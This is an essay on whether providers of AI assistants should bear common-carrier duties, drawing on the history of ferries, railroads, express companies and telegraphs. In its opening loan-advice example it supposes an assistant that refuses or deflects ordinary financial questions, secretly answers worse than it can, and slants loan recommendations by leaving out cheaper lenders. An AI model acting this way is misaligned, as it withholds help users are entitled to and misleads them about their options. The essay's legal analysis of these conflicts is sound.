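# Should Providers of General AI Assistants Owe Users Duties Like Those of Common Carriers?

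## The question and the legal terms behind it

A common carrier is a business, such as a ferry, stagecoach or railway, that offers to carry people, goods or messages for anyone who pays. English and American law restricts such a business more than an ordinary firm, requiring it to serve everyone on reasonable terms and to take responsibility for what it carries. Around 2020, some American lawyers and legislators began to argue that social media companies should have similar duties, and the argument has since spread to companies that run general AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has spoken of a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) reports that the idea is increasingly common and asks what it would mean in law.

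The comparison with electricity is limited. A power company has little reason to care how a customer uses the current, but a company that runs an assistant often has a stake in what the assistant tells people, and the company's interests may differ from theirs.

### One request, four conflicts

Suppose a woman owes $8,000 on credit cards. A lender offers to replace the debt with a five-year loan at 14 percent, and she asks an assistant whether to accept. It is easy to calculate that the loan would cost her about $3,170 in interest, but advising her is harder because the answer depends on her income, her habits and what other lenders would charge. She wants a frank and competent answer, while the company that provides the assistant may want something else at four points.

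The company may not want the model to answer her, because financial advice can bring lawsuits. It might train the model to decline or to reply with generalities about consulting a professional. After an open refusal, she can at least look elsewhere, but she has no way of knowing if the company lets the model give a weaker answer than it could.

The company also sets the terms on which it serves her. It might keep its better model for subscribers, change the price, or close her account. If she were building a budgeting app that competed with one of the company's products, it might have a reason to cut her off.

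To get useful advice, she has had to describe her debts, her pay and perhaps the divorce or illness behind them. The company can also store all this, train later models on it, or use it to decide which advertisements she sees.

Finally, the recommendation itself may favor certain loans if lenders pay for a place in the reply or the company sells loans of its own. The reply can be biased in this way without containing a false statement, because it can leave out a cheaper credit union.

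Who owes her any duty depends on where she typed the question. The *provider* is the company that develops the model and runs it as a service. The *user* is the person who types the request and relies on the answer. An *operator* is a business that builds a product on the provider's model, usually by sending requests through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. When she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both provider and operator. When she uses the chat window on a lender's website, the lender is the operator, and few people would be surprised if it recommended its own loans. The operator is also the provider's customer, so it can have its own complaints against the provider.

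### Carriers, utilities and fiduciaries

Lawyers apply ideas from three bodies of law to these conflicts. The law of common carriers is the oldest. A *public utility* is a provider of an essential service, such as water or electricity, whose rates, quality and coverage a public authority regulates. The two categories overlap, and the public utility category has never had a precise boundary. According to Sitaraman, it has included railways, pipelines, banks and telephone companies, and at one time slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers decided which businesses belonged by their resemblance to one another. These businesses tended to supply a service that people needed for many other activities, and competition was usually weak because of high fixed costs, a network that grew more valuable with each member, or the difficulty of switching to a rival.

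A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in the interest of the person they serve. A carrier's duty is different. A railway that hauled every farmer's grain at one fair price had met its duty, even if the farmer would have done better to sell at home. In the loan example, a provider that steered every user toward the same bad lender would be treating them all alike without acting in their interest.

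Carriers have classically owed four duties. They must serve everyone who asks and can pay, charge reasonable rates, refrain from unjust discrimination between customers, and take care of what they carry. The duty to serve has exceptions. In an 1835 steamboat case, Justice Joseph Story held that the owners could turn away passengers who made disturbances or refused to obey reasonable rules. The rule against discrimination forbids only "unjust" discrimination, so a carrier may treat two customers differently if it has a reason the law accepts. Congress kept the word "unjust" when it applied the rule to railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Under the duty of care, a carrier of goods was in effect their insurer and had to pay for a loss even when it had not been careless.

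The duties of common carriers fit the four conflicts unevenly. The duty to serve applies to refusals, and the rules on rates and discrimination apply to the terms of access. The duty of care has some bearing on how a provider handles what users tell it. None of the duties obviously covers slanted recommendations, though the ban on discrimination comes close when a provider pushes its own product ahead of a rival's.

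### From the Humber ferry to the Chicago grain warehouses

Histories of common carriers' duties usually start with a case from 1348. A ferryman on the Humber, in the north of England, agreed to take John Bukton's mare across, but he overloaded his boat with other horses and the mare drowned. Bukton sued in the royal court. Teddy Ray's *Off the Rails* (2024) explains that he should have lost, because the royal judges heard claims for broken promises only where there was a sealed document, and claims for wrongs only where there had been force. His case had neither, but the judges found for him on the ground that overloading the boat was itself a wrong. The ruling was the beginning of a duty of care, since the ferryman had taken on a job and done it badly. It did not create a duty to serve, because he had not turned anyone away.

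Over the following centuries courts extended this liability to surgeons, smiths, barbers and carpenters. At first a customer had to prove a specific promise. In 1441 a court threw out a claim against a man whose medicines had killed a horse, because the owner had shown neither a promise nor that the man was a "common" surgeon, that is, one who treated horses for the public as a business. When someone had a common calling, the courts treated his offer to the public, which lawyers call *holding out*, as the promise. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, applied the idea to innkeepers. He wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign and opens his house to travellers has undertaken to lodge them all, and that a traveller refused without good reason can sue.

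By then most trades were losing their special status, because offering services to the public had become common and the general law of negligence had begun to cover bad workmanship. Innkeepers and carriers kept the heavier duties, and the judges' reasons for this are the part of the history most relevant to AI.

One reason for these duties was that customers depended on the business. In 1835 an English judge held that an innkeeper should have admitted a guest who arrived after midnight on a Sunday, because inns exist to serve travellers caught out late on a bad road. In 1849 a Georgia court declined to put the same duty on a health resort, whose guests came for a season and could settle terms beforehand. The other reason was the opportunity for fraud. Chief Justice John Holt argued in 1701 that carriers had to answer for every loss because their customers' trust gave them the chance "to cheat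 all people". A carrier could arrange with thieves to be robbed, and the owner of the goods could never prove it.

An assistant's user resembles the resort guest in that she signs up in advance and isn't left stranded if the assistant declines her question. But she also resembles the shipper, because she can't see why the assistant gave the answer it did or where her words went afterwards. Holt was worried about that kind of blindness.

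A separate line of thought concerned property. In a treatise on seaports, the seventeenth-century judge Sir Matthew Hale discussed wharves and cranes that everyone using a port had to use. Their owners could charge only "reasonable and moderate" amounts, a phrase quoted in the reference article *Affected With a Public Interest*. Hale described such property as "affected with a public interest" and no longer purely private. An English court relied on this idea in 1810, in *Allnutt v. Inglis*. The London Dock Company held the only licence to warehouse imported wine, and the court ruled that a company with such a monopoly had to let merchants use its warehouses at a reasonable price. Lord Ellenborough, the presiding judge, added that the duty might lapse if the Crown licensed other warehouses.

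Hale's phrase entered American constitutional law through a dispute over the price of storing grain. Nine firms acting together could fix that price in Chicago, according to the University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case*, and the harvest of a vast farming region had to pass through their warehouses. Illinois set a maximum charge, and the owners objected that the state was taking their property without due process of law. They lost in *Munn v. Illinois*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 1 March 1877, by seven votes to two according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for the Court, pointed out that governments had fixed the prices of ferrymen, bakers, millers and innkeepers for centuries. He then went far beyond what the case required, stating that anyone who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest "grants to the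 public an interest in that use" and must accept public control of it.

But the public has an interest in nearly everything. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that Hale and the wine case concerned privileges granted by government, and that the Chicago owners had none. In 1934, in *Nebbia v. New York*, the Court in effect stopped using the phrase to mark off special businesses, holding that it meant only that a business was open to ordinary regulation. American legislatures have had wide power over prices ever since, whether or not a business resembles a common carrier. Carrier status still matters because it affects what a court may order without a statute and how much constitutional protection a company keeps.

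### Who counts as a carrier

Current arguments rely on two competing tests. The first is whether a business holds itself out as serving everyone. In an 1850 case about a cargo of figs lost in a collision, an English court said that a person who offers to carry goods for everyone, as a business, is a common carrier. Someone who bargains separately with each customer is a private carrier and may refuse anyone. The second test is market power. Its supporters argue that a firm should have to serve customers who have nowhere else to go. Justice Joseph Bradley, who had been in the *Munn* majority, later explained that decision as a case about monopoly.

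An assistant that anyone can open in a browser seems to pass the first test easily, but its terms of use complicate the matter. In a case about a Florida law that restricted how social media companies could remove users and posts, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that the companies had never offered to carry everything because, as the digital rights organisation EFF (2022) summarises the ruling, users have always had to accept the platforms' rules. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, considering a similar Texas law, concluded instead that a company holds itself out to the public when it offers everyone the same terms. Either reading could apply to AI providers, whose usage policies also apply to everyone and forbid many uses.

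Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, sees a deeper problem in the test itself. A firm becomes a carrier by serving everyone without discrimination, which is also a carrier's main duty. So a firm that starts to discriminate is no longer holding itself out as serving everyone, and the duty it seemed to be breaking no longer applies. If the provider in the loan example had announced from the start that its assistant does not discuss personal debt, the woman could not say it had ever offered to. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, made the same complaint about a rule for internet providers, which on this logic amounted to a "simple prohibition against false advertising". Such a prohibition would still help users by catching a provider that promised full help and secretly gave less, but it would not oblige any provider to promise full help.

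Reid also rejects market power as a test for common carrier status. Many transport firms with competitors have been common carriers, while dominant sellers of eyeglasses, office supplies and candy have not. Reid accepts that monopoly can be a good reason for imposing a duty to serve, but argues that courts cannot use it to identify which firms already have one.

Ray also rejects market power as a test, but believes that the older law made sense. In Ray's account, it had two separate tracks. The first existed to protect travellers and shippers, and covered innkeepers and businesses that held themselves out as carriers of people or goods. They had to serve everyone and take strict care. The second covered businesses that had accepted a franchise from government: a legal monopoly, the use of public land or of the power to take private land, or public money. In return, they had to serve everyone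 at reasonable rates. A natural monopoly might lead a government to grant a franchise, but the duty came from the franchise. Innkeepers support Ray's case, because there is no sign that the courts ever excused one for having a competitor nearby.

The two-track account also answers the charge that holding out is a circular test. The test worked for inns because travellers had set out relying on the sign. It became empty when courts extended it from inns and wagons to businesses on the other track.

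Ray concludes that social media platforms fit neither track. AI providers probably don't either. They hold themselves out to the public, but Ray's first track also requires custody of property that the carrier could steal, and users send them questions rather than goods. Nineteenth-century courts held that telegraph messages did not qualify, partly because the company had nothing to gain by keeping them. That reason is weaker for a company that can train its next model on what users write. As for the second track, a company can write and sell software without a monopoly grant or a right of way. Public money is the most likely way for a provider to qualify, but that would depend on what the provider had accepted and for what purpose.

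How far this should settle the question depends on the method of interpretation. Ray looks for what "common carrier" meant when the Bill of Rights (1791) and the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) were ratified, so he can dismiss *Munn* as a mistake. A reader who does not think the meaning was fixed in 1868 has less reason to dismiss it. Reid studies the period after the Civil War, when Congress and the states wrote separate statutes for telegraphs, telephones and cable television, each with its own scope and definition of discrimination. He finds no common body of law, only analogies that people use to support policies they already favour. Ray's account of a coherent early law and Reid's account of a fragmented later one can both be right. If they are, calling AI providers common carriers means very little until someone specifies which carriers and which duties.

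### Courts and legislatures

Reid separates three questions that the phrase "common carriage" combines: which firms are covered, what rules they must follow, and whether those rules are compatible with the First Amendment, which protects private speakers from government control. The answers depend a good deal on who gives them. A court may find that a firm already *is* a common carrier, while a legislature may decide to *make* certain firms behave like carriers. The Eleventh Circuit said it could not tell which of these Florida was claiming, and it rejected both.

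A court's finding that a company is a common carrier applies to past conduct and requires no new statute. Ray points out that if a company is a carrier at common law, anyone it wrongly refuses can sue, and under the second track judges can also strike down unreasonable rates. This would be an abrupt change for AI, because any refusal by an assistant could lead to a lawsuit, and judges would decide case by case which refusals were reasonable. An Ohio court has had to consider a common-law carrier claim about Google's search engine.

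A legislature can be more selective, imposing some duties and not others, and it need not show that a provider resembles a traditional carrier such as a ferryman. For instance, it might require providers to publish prices and give notice of refusals without requiring them to answer every question. The summary at the head of the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of *Munn* treats rate-setting by statute as a new way to apply an old principle. Sitaraman takes a similar approach to AI, first deciding which layers of the industry warrant regulation and then which tools of utility law suit each of them.

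In the Eleventh Circuit's view, a legislature cannot remove a company's First Amendment rights by calling it a common carrier. Ray agrees, and argues that otherwise any legislature could avoid constitutional limits by changing a definition. The Supreme Court could have ruled on the point in 2024, when it considered the Florida and Texas cases together. It sent both back to the lower courts, and the majority opinion did not mention common carriers.

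## Railroads: equal rates and dangerous cargo

American railroads had a duty to treat shippers equally long before Congress regulated them. They met both tests in the older law, since they offered to carry for everyone and had used the government's power to take land. Ray cites an 1831 New York ruling, made about a year after the country's first commercial railroads opened, that a railroad would be liable if it turned away a passenger or goods without a reasonable excuse. In 1874 a New Jersey court ruled against a railroad that gave some companies better rates than others. But the duty was of little use to a shipper unless he could find out what his rivals paid, as George Rice, an Ohio oil refiner, did.

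### Thirty-five cents a barrel

Rice had a refinery in Marietta, Ohio, and brought crude oil there by rail from nearby Macksburg. In the winter of 1884–85 he paid 17½ cents a barrel. The Standard Oil Company shipped about seven times as much over the same line. In February 1885 it threatened to build a pipeline instead, and the railroad agreed to carry Standard's oil for 10 cents a barrel, charge everyone else 35 cents, and give the extra 25 cents to Standard.

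These terms come from a letter quoted in *Handy and Another, Trustees, v. Cleveland & M. R. Co.*, a ruling of the federal circuit court for southern Ohio. The railroad was insolvent, and a receiver named Phineas Pease was running it under court supervision. Pease told his lawyer that Standard would clear $25 a day on Rice's oil alone, and he agreed with Rice that the aim was to crush Rice. At 25 cents a barrel, $25 a day meant that Rice shipped 100 barrels daily, compared with Standard's 700. Standard would pay $70 a day to ship its own oil, but Rice's money would reduce its net cost to $45, or about 6.4 cents a barrel. Rice would pay more than five times as much per barrel for the same trip.

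The railroad would earn less from each of Rice's barrels than before, because it would keep only 10 cents, but it would gain Standard's traffic. Pease's lawyer, Edward Rapallo, advised him not to collect money from one shipper and pay it to another, but suggested ways for Standard to get the 25 cents without the money passing through Pease's hands. He added that even if Rice later forced a refund, the railroad would still be better off.

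Pease denied ever paying Standard any of Rice's money. Judge Baxter accepted this for the time being and ordered an investigation. The railroad's freight agent explained in the *Testimony of F. G. Carrel* that he had collected 35 cents on each barrel, paid 10 to the receiver and sent 25 to the Macksburg Pipe Line Company, which belonged to Standard. Rice shipped 1,360 barrels between 26 March and 28 April 1885, so the pipeline company received $340, or about $10 a day. This was well short of the $25 a day Pease had expected, but the rates were those in his letter. The pipeline company returned the money at the end of October, after Rice had gone to court. By then he had built a pipe to the river and stopped using the railroad.

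Baxter removed Pease and ordered a refund because, in his view, the railroad's charter and Ohio law required it to carry for everyone at the same rate "under like circumstances". A railroad that met this duty could make as much money as it liked, but it could not make one shipper "pay tribute to his rival".

Rice won under existing law, but he had an unusual advantage because a receiver ran the railroad. The receiver worked for the court, so the judge could demand to see his contracts and could dismiss him. Shippers on a solvent railroad would have had much more trouble proving that a secret rate existed.

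### The Interstate Commerce Act

Congress tried to make such rates easier to detect and punish with the Interstate Commerce Act, approved on 4 February 1887. It was the first federal law to regulate an industry, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The act covered only journeys that crossed a state or national border, so it would not have applied to Rice's oil.

The Act first required every charge to be "reasonable and just", but Congress gave no formula for deciding what was reasonable. A rate could satisfy this rule and still be unfair to a shipper whose competitor paid less. The next section therefore barred carriers from using a "special rate, rebate, drawback, or other device" to charge one customer more than another for a similar service at about the same time. The words "or other device" would have covered Rapallo's suggestions.

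The comparison applied only where the circumstances were "substantially similar", and courts had to decide which differences counted. In one case in the Federal Reporter involving an oil shipper, the court held that the higher cost of handling a small shipment did not by itself justify a higher rate. But in 1890 the federal court in southern Ohio allowed a railroad to sell tickets for parties of ten at two cents a mile per person while single travellers paid three. The court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Baltimore & O. R. Co.* that the discount was lawful because the railroad offered it to the public generally and the single fare was reasonable. Standard's rate would have failed the first condition, since no other shipper could get it at any volume.

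A separate section prohibited any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, company, place or kind of traffic. This covered more than price, so a railroad that charged two mills the same rate could still violate it by always supplying cars to one of them first. The section also required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, though no railroad had to let a competitor use its tracks or terminals.

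Railroads often competed for freight between big cities but had no rivals at the small stations in between. A railroad might therefore charge less for a whole journey than for part of it, making the small towns pay for the price war in the cities. The Act's long-haul and short-haul rule prohibited charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. This rule, too, applied only under "substantially similar" circumstances until Congress deleted that phrase in 1910, as Fetter notes in *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*. The regulator could also grant exceptions.

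All these rules depended on the published tariff. Railroads had to print their rates in large type, keep copies at every station, and file them with the government. They could cut a rate at once but had to give ten days' notice of an increase. While a tariff was in force, they had to charge exactly the listed price. A shipper no longer had to find out what a rival paid, because charging any other price was itself illegal.

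Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the Act. Its five members could not own railroad stock, and they could demand to see a railroad's books. A shipper could take a complaint to the Commission or sue for damages and legal fees in federal court, but not both. Wilful violations carried fines of up to $5,000 each.

The National Archives judges that the law "was not very effective", partly because some provisions encouraged competition while others restrained it, and partly because it was hard to determine which rates were discriminatory. In 1903 Congress tightened the rules with the Elkins Act, which made even a single shipment below the published rate a violation.

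### When the railroad owned the coal

Equal rates could not protect a shipper who competed with the railroad. Suppose a railroad owned a coal mine and raised its published freight rate on all coal by a dollar a ton. An independent mine would lose a dollar on every ton. The railroad's own mine would pay the same dollar, but to its owner, so the combined business would lose nothing.

Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry across state lines any goods that it had mined, made or produced, or in which it had an interest. The clause exempted timber and things the railroad needed for its own operations. It removed the railroad's reason to favour its own goods, so no one had to prove that a particular rate was unfair.

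The clause's success depended on what counted as the railroad's own. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the clause to coal belonging to a separate company merely because the railroad held its stock. A newspaper report of the decision, *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market from Their Own Coal Mines*, described a "Big Hole in the Law" because railroads could own shares in coal companies or sell their coal before it was loaded. One railroad set up a coal company with the same management to take ownership of its coal before the trains left. In *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co.* (1915), the Court ruled against that arrangement, which the railroad had by then used for years.

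The clause has found new supporters, including Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later led the Federal Trade Commission. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) writes that large online platforms have a conflict of interest because they sell their own products in competition with businesses that depend on them, and that they can exploit this conflict to entrench their dominance. The historian Branden Adams is more cautious, writing in *Coalminers and Coordination Rights* that the clause was aimed chiefly at railroad control of coal mines and that anyone using it as a precedent needs to take that setting into account.

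### The express companies

Some of a railroad's business customers wanted to run their own businesses on its trains. Express companies collected money, jewellery, fresh fish and other urgent or valuable parcels, and sent them by passenger train in the care of their own messengers. They rented part of the baggage car under contracts that either side could end at short notice. In 1880 several railroads gave notice, intending to do the express business themselves, and the express companies sued to stay on the trains.

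The lower courts ordered the railroads to keep carrying the express companies on equal terms and limited the price. In the *Express Cases* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those orders. Chief Justice Waite, who had written *Munn v. Illinois*, found that no railroad had offered to be "a common carrier of common carriers". The railroads had always dealt with express companies by special contract, usually with only one per line. They were still willing to carry the companies' parcels on the same terms as anyone else's. In Waite's view, the railroads' duty was to the public, and it did not matter who supplied express service as long as the public got adequate service.

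Waite also had practical reasons. Space in a baggage car is limited, and one express company could sometimes fill it. A court ordering access would have to decide how much space each company got, on which trains and at what price. He thought legislatures should make those decisions, and noted that New Hampshire and Maine had already passed laws requiring equal facilities for all express companies.

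Justice Samuel Miller, dissenting, thought the decision left the entire express business "wholly at the mercy of the railroad companies". The express companies had offered to pay a reasonable price, and he saw no reason a court could not set one, as courts did whenever people disagreed about the value of a service. Miller better described what was at stake for the express companies, which had invested millions of dollars. But Waite's point about contracts was also strong, because the express companies had knowingly built their business on permission that the railroads could withdraw.

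The Act of the following year gave competing carriers only limited help. In *Little Rock & M. R. Co. v. St. Louis* (1894), a federal court in Arkansas held that a railroad could let one connecting line use its tracks and exclude the others. A business that builds a product on an AI provider's model is in much the same position as the express companies, particularly if the provider sells a similar product.

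### What was in the box

A duty to carry for everyone raises the question of dangerous goods. In March 1866 a man left a 329-pound wooden box at a New York wharf for the express firm Wells, Fargo to carry to California. Nobody asked what was in it. When it reached San Francisco, it was leaking a liquid resembling sweet oil, and the firm took it to its offices for inspection. An employee began to open it with a mallet and chisel. The box contained nitroglycerine, then almost unknown outside laboratories and a few mines, and the explosion killed everyone present and wrecked the building.

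Wells, Fargo accepted responsibility for damage to the rooms it rented. The landlord wanted payment for the rest of the damage, arguing that a firm shipping thousands of boxes had a duty to know what was in them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *The Nitro-Glycerine Case* (1872). Justice Field reasoned that if carriers had to know the contents of packages, they would need the right to inspect them and to refuse any customer who objected. That would cause great inconvenience and "seldom lead to any good". So a carrier did not have to know what was in an ordinary-looking package and could not require the customer to disclose it. If something gave good reason to suspect danger, the carrier could ask questions and refuse the package if it got no answer. Field also cited an English ruling that a shipper who sends dangerous goods must give notice of them.

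The rule was a compromise between access and safety, and had two limits. Field said it applied "in the absence of any special legislation", so lawmakers could require more. It also depended on what people knew at the time. Eight days before the San Francisco explosion, another shipment of nitroglycerine had destroyed a steamer at Aspinwall, on the Panama route, but the news had not yet arrived. Field observed that the same conduct could be careful under one state of knowledge and grossly negligent under another. A firm that used a hammer on a similar leaking box a year later would have had a much weaker defence.

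### Equal treatment in separate cars

The law also let carriers make reasonable rules for passengers, and for decades they used this power to separate passengers by race. The ICC recognised from the start that the ban on undue prejudice protected Black passengers. But it interpreted the ban as requiring equal comfort, and let railroads put Black passengers in separate cars.

Even this limited promise was not kept for Arthur Mitchell, a Chicago congressman and then the only Black member of Congress. In April 1937 he was travelling to Hot Springs, Arkansas, on a first-class ticket. After the train entered the state, the conductor ordered him out of the Pullman car, although it had a free seat, and threatened him with arrest. Arkansas law required separate accommodation for Black and white passengers. The car for Black passengers had no air conditioning and had running water only in the women's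 section. First-class white passengers also had access to the train's only dining car.

The Commission dismissed his complaint by seven votes to five, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Mitchell v. United States*. It accepted that the railroad had treated him worse, but thought this "plainly not unjust or undue" because so few Black passengers asked for first-class places. The conductor estimated fewer than one a year. Mitchell took the case to the Supreme Court and argued it himself. The Commission defended its decision alongside the railroads, but the federal government sided with Mitchell.

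Mitchell won unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1941. In *Mitchell v. United States*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that equal treatment was a personal right, so it did not matter how many people claimed it. A railroad could decline to provide a service for lack of demand, but if it provided one, it had to treat passengers equally. Hughes avoided ruling on segregation itself by treating the case as a question of equality. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a dispute over dining cars, the Court relied heavily on his opinion, but segregation on interstate trains lasted until January 1956.

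The Act had prohibited "undue" prejudice since 1887, but for most of that time open racial discrimination continued because the people applying the law did not consider the discrimination undue. A legislature that wanted to bar AI providers from discriminating on particular grounds would do better to name those grounds.

### Whom the regulator protected

The Commission's part in Mitchell's case gives some support to a wider objection, that a regulator may come to protect the industry it oversees. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. Railroads could benefit from the published tariff, for example, because none could win traffic by quietly charging less than its listed price, which helped them all keep rates high. In 1935 Congress also put interstate trucking under the Commission. New trucking firms, which might have taken freight from the railroads, then needed the Commission's permission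 to enter the business.

But the ban on secret discounts also protected small shippers like Rice, so it was not necessarily written for the railroads, even though it helped them. The 1887 Act also prohibited *pooling*, in which competing railroads shared out traffic or earnings. Railroads trying to keep prices up would have wanted pooling to be legal. And customers did not have to rely on the Commission's goodwill, because the Act allowed them to sue.

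This last safeguard was weaker than it looked, because by Mitchell's time courts expected a shipper or passenger to ask the Commission first whether a discrimination was unjust. Mitchell did not get the Commission's answer overturned until 1941, four years after his journey. Still, his case shows that a clear duty can survive an unsympathetic regulator if courts can review the regulator's actions. The capture objection is most persuasive against powers to set minimum prices or keep out new firms, and weaker against a duty to publish prices, particularly if customers can enforce that duty themselves. For AI, that is a reason to be more wary of licensing providers than of requiring them to disclose their terms.

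### Freight and answers

Several railroad duties depend on moving physical things. The long-haul and short-haul rule needs a route with places along it, and an AI service has nothing comparable. Carriers had near-absolute liability for lost goods because they had custody of them, whereas a user who sends a question to an AI assistant still has the question.

The rule in the nitroglycerine case depends on the package being closed. Wells, Fargo could not see inside it, and Field did not want every shipper to have to open one. An AI model has to process a request to answer it, so a provider can't claim the same ignorance of the contents. The provider may still know little about the user's purpose, since a question about a toxic chemical could come from a student or a poisoner. The provider's model also writes the dangerous part of the answer, while Wells, Fargo only moved what someone else had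 packed. Both differences give a provider more reason to refuse hazardous requests than a nineteenth-century carrier had to refuse hazardous cargo.

Limited computing capacity is partly comparable to the limited space that mattered so much to Waite, since a provider may be unable to serve every large customer at full speed. But computing time is easier to divide than a baggage car, so scarcity would more often justify limiting use than completely excluding a competitor.

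The rules on prices do not depend on carrying physical cargo. A provider could publish its rates, give notice of increases and offer the same discounts to every business that met the same conditions. If it secretly charged one budgeting app more than a favoured competitor and passed the difference to that competitor, the favoured app would be in Standard's position and the other in Rice's. The reasons for prohibiting the arrangement would be the same as for the railroads.

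Applying the duty of equal service would be harder. Rice knew that his barrel had travelled from Macksburg to Marietta, and a court could compare that trip with Standard's. Two users who pay the same price for an AI service may get answers of different quality without either noticing. If the tariff listed only prices, the provider could give one of them a weaker model. To prevent that, the published terms would also have to specify which model users get, what limits apply and when the provider may substitute another model.

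## The telegraph: impartial transmission, errors and secrecy

From the 1840s, American courts and legislatures had to decide how much of the law of carriers applied to telegraph companies, which carried messages rather than goods. Courts agreed that a company had to accept messages from everyone, but gave different reasons. Some, as Ray explains, called the companies "common carriers of news" and argued by analogy with parcels. Others pointed to the public powers companies used to run wires along streets and across private land. The New Jersey Supreme Court relied on those powers in 1881, holding that a company that could take land had a duty "to transmit all messages which may be offered", even if the legislature had not stated one.

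### First come, first served

Several legislatures explicitly required telegraph companies to transmit messages impartially. New York passed its telegraph act on 12 April 1848, according to genealogy.bio's *Gazetteer of New York, 1860 & 1861*. The current version of the rule, in the New York State Senate's *Transmission of dispatches*, requires a company to accept messages from other telegraph companies and from anyone who pays its usual charge. The company must send them "with impartiality and good faith" and in the order it receives them, or pay the sender $100. A Maryland law of 1868, in a code kept by the Maryland State Archives, imposed the same duties and penalty.

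The order of transmission mattered because messages had to wait for the wire. A merchant whose offer went out an hour after a rival's could lose the deal, even though the company had refused nobody. The fixed penalty also helped senders because they didn't have to prove what the delay had cost them.

Legislatures made exceptions. New York and Indiana let companies arrange with newspapers to send news of general interest out of turn, and Indiana also put messages to and from officers of justice ahead of all others. In the nineteenth century New York also excused a company from carrying messages for a competitor with a parallel line.

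Western Union, the largest company, tried to extend this last exception. A rival competed with it between the West and New York City but had no line from there to the Atlantic cables. When the rival brought messages bound for Europe, Western Union refused them unless each came with a power of attorney from the original sender. The New York Court of Common Pleas ruled against Western Union in 1873. It held that the exception applied only if the companies competed on the stretch of line the rival wanted to use, and they did not. The power of attorney would have had to come by post, which would have defeated the purpose of a telegram and left the European business to Western Union. The court declined to set prices, but held that a company could not give some customers worse terms than others who were "similarly situated" without a good reason. The rival obtained under a statute roughly what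 the express companies failed to obtain from the U.S. Supreme Court in 1886.

State laws were less useful once a message crossed state lines. In April 1883, William Pendleton sent a telegram from Indiana to Rosa Pendleton in Ottumwa, Iowa. The Ottumwa office mailed it because the address was more than a mile away, and it arrived the next morning. Indiana law required delivery by messenger within the town, so he sued for the $100 penalty. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Pendleton* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Indiana could not regulate how a company delivered messages in another state.

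### Two newspapers in Lincoln

Western Union later argued that no law limited its prices for messages between states. It was responding to a complaint from a Nebraska newspaper, the *Lincoln Daily Call*, which received Associated Press reports over Western Union's wires. The *Call* paid $75 a month for up to 1,500 words a day, or $5 a month for each 100 daily words. Its competitor, the *State Journal*, paid $1.50 for each 100, a rate at which the *Call* would have paid $22.50 a month.

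The *Call*'s publisher sued in 1891 and won, but the Nebraska Supreme Court overturned the verdict because serving the two papers involved different costs, and nobody had shown how large a difference in price those costs could justify. The publisher won again at a second trial, where it had to prove that the difference in price was out of proportion to the difference in service, and could recover only the unreasonable part. The judge told the jury to consider such things as day and night work and what other customers paid.

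Western Union then took its case to the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that only Congress could regulate interstate messages and that Congress had not yet regulated these prices. The Court rejected this argument in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901). Justice David Brewer found it "startling" that a carrier anywhere in the country might be free of the ordinary obligations. The Court held that the common law applied to interstate business unless Congress changed it, and that it prohibited price differences that did not reflect differences in service. Even a real difference in service justified only a reasonable difference in price. Congress later brought telegraphs under the Interstate Commerce Act, and in 1934 under the Communications Act.

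The publisher had needed two trials and ten years to win. It struggled to get evidence because the company that set the prices was also the one that knew the costs.

### The wool dealer's telegram

On 16 June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, paid $1.15 to send a telegram to William Toland, his buyer in Kansas. It was in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought". Between two offices in Kansas the word became "buy", which had its ordinary meaning. The letters *a* and *u* differed by a single dot in the telegraph alphabet. Toland therefore read Primrose's report that he had bought 500,000 pounds of wool as an order to buy that amount. He bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

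The back of the telegraph form limited the company's liability to the price of the message. A customer could pay 50 percent more to have the message telegraphed back and compared with the original, and the company would then accept liability for up to fifty times what it had charged. Customers could also buy insurance, at 1 percent of the amount at risk for distances up to 1,000 miles and 2 percent for longer distances. Cover for $20,000 between Philadelphia and western Kansas would have cost $400, on top of the charge for a repeated message. The form separately excluded errors in coded messages, so Primrose probably could not have recovered much by paying more. But a repeated message would probably have exposed the mistake before Toland bought any wool.

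Primrose's lawyers argued that a telegraph company was a common carrier and so could not use a printed form to escape liability for its own negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894). Justice Horace Gray accepted that telegraph companies had to "serve all customers alike", but held that they were not common carriers and did not have the same liabilities.

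Gray's explanation drew on the old fear that carriers would steal the goods entrusted to them. A telegraph company has no goods to steal. It also has to turn written words into electrical signals and back again, which makes mistakes likely. And while a carrier can ask what goods are worth and charge accordingly, a telegraph company usually cannot tell what a message is worth, since the same dozen words might be a greeting or a very large order for wool.

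The company could still be liable for carelessness, but Gray thought the form's limit on that liability was reasonable. Customers could send unimportant messages cheaply at their own risk and pay more for important ones. Even railroads could make such bargains. In an earlier case, the court upheld a railroad's liability limit of $200 a horse, although one was a racehorse worth $15,000.

Gray also relied on the fact that the message was in code. Under general contract law, a company that breaks an agreement pays only for losses that both sides could have expected when they made it. The clerk in Philadelphia knew that Primrose dealt in wool, but he could not have guessed that one wrong letter would cause a huge purchase. Under this rule, too, Primrose could recover only his $1.15. Two justices dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company*.

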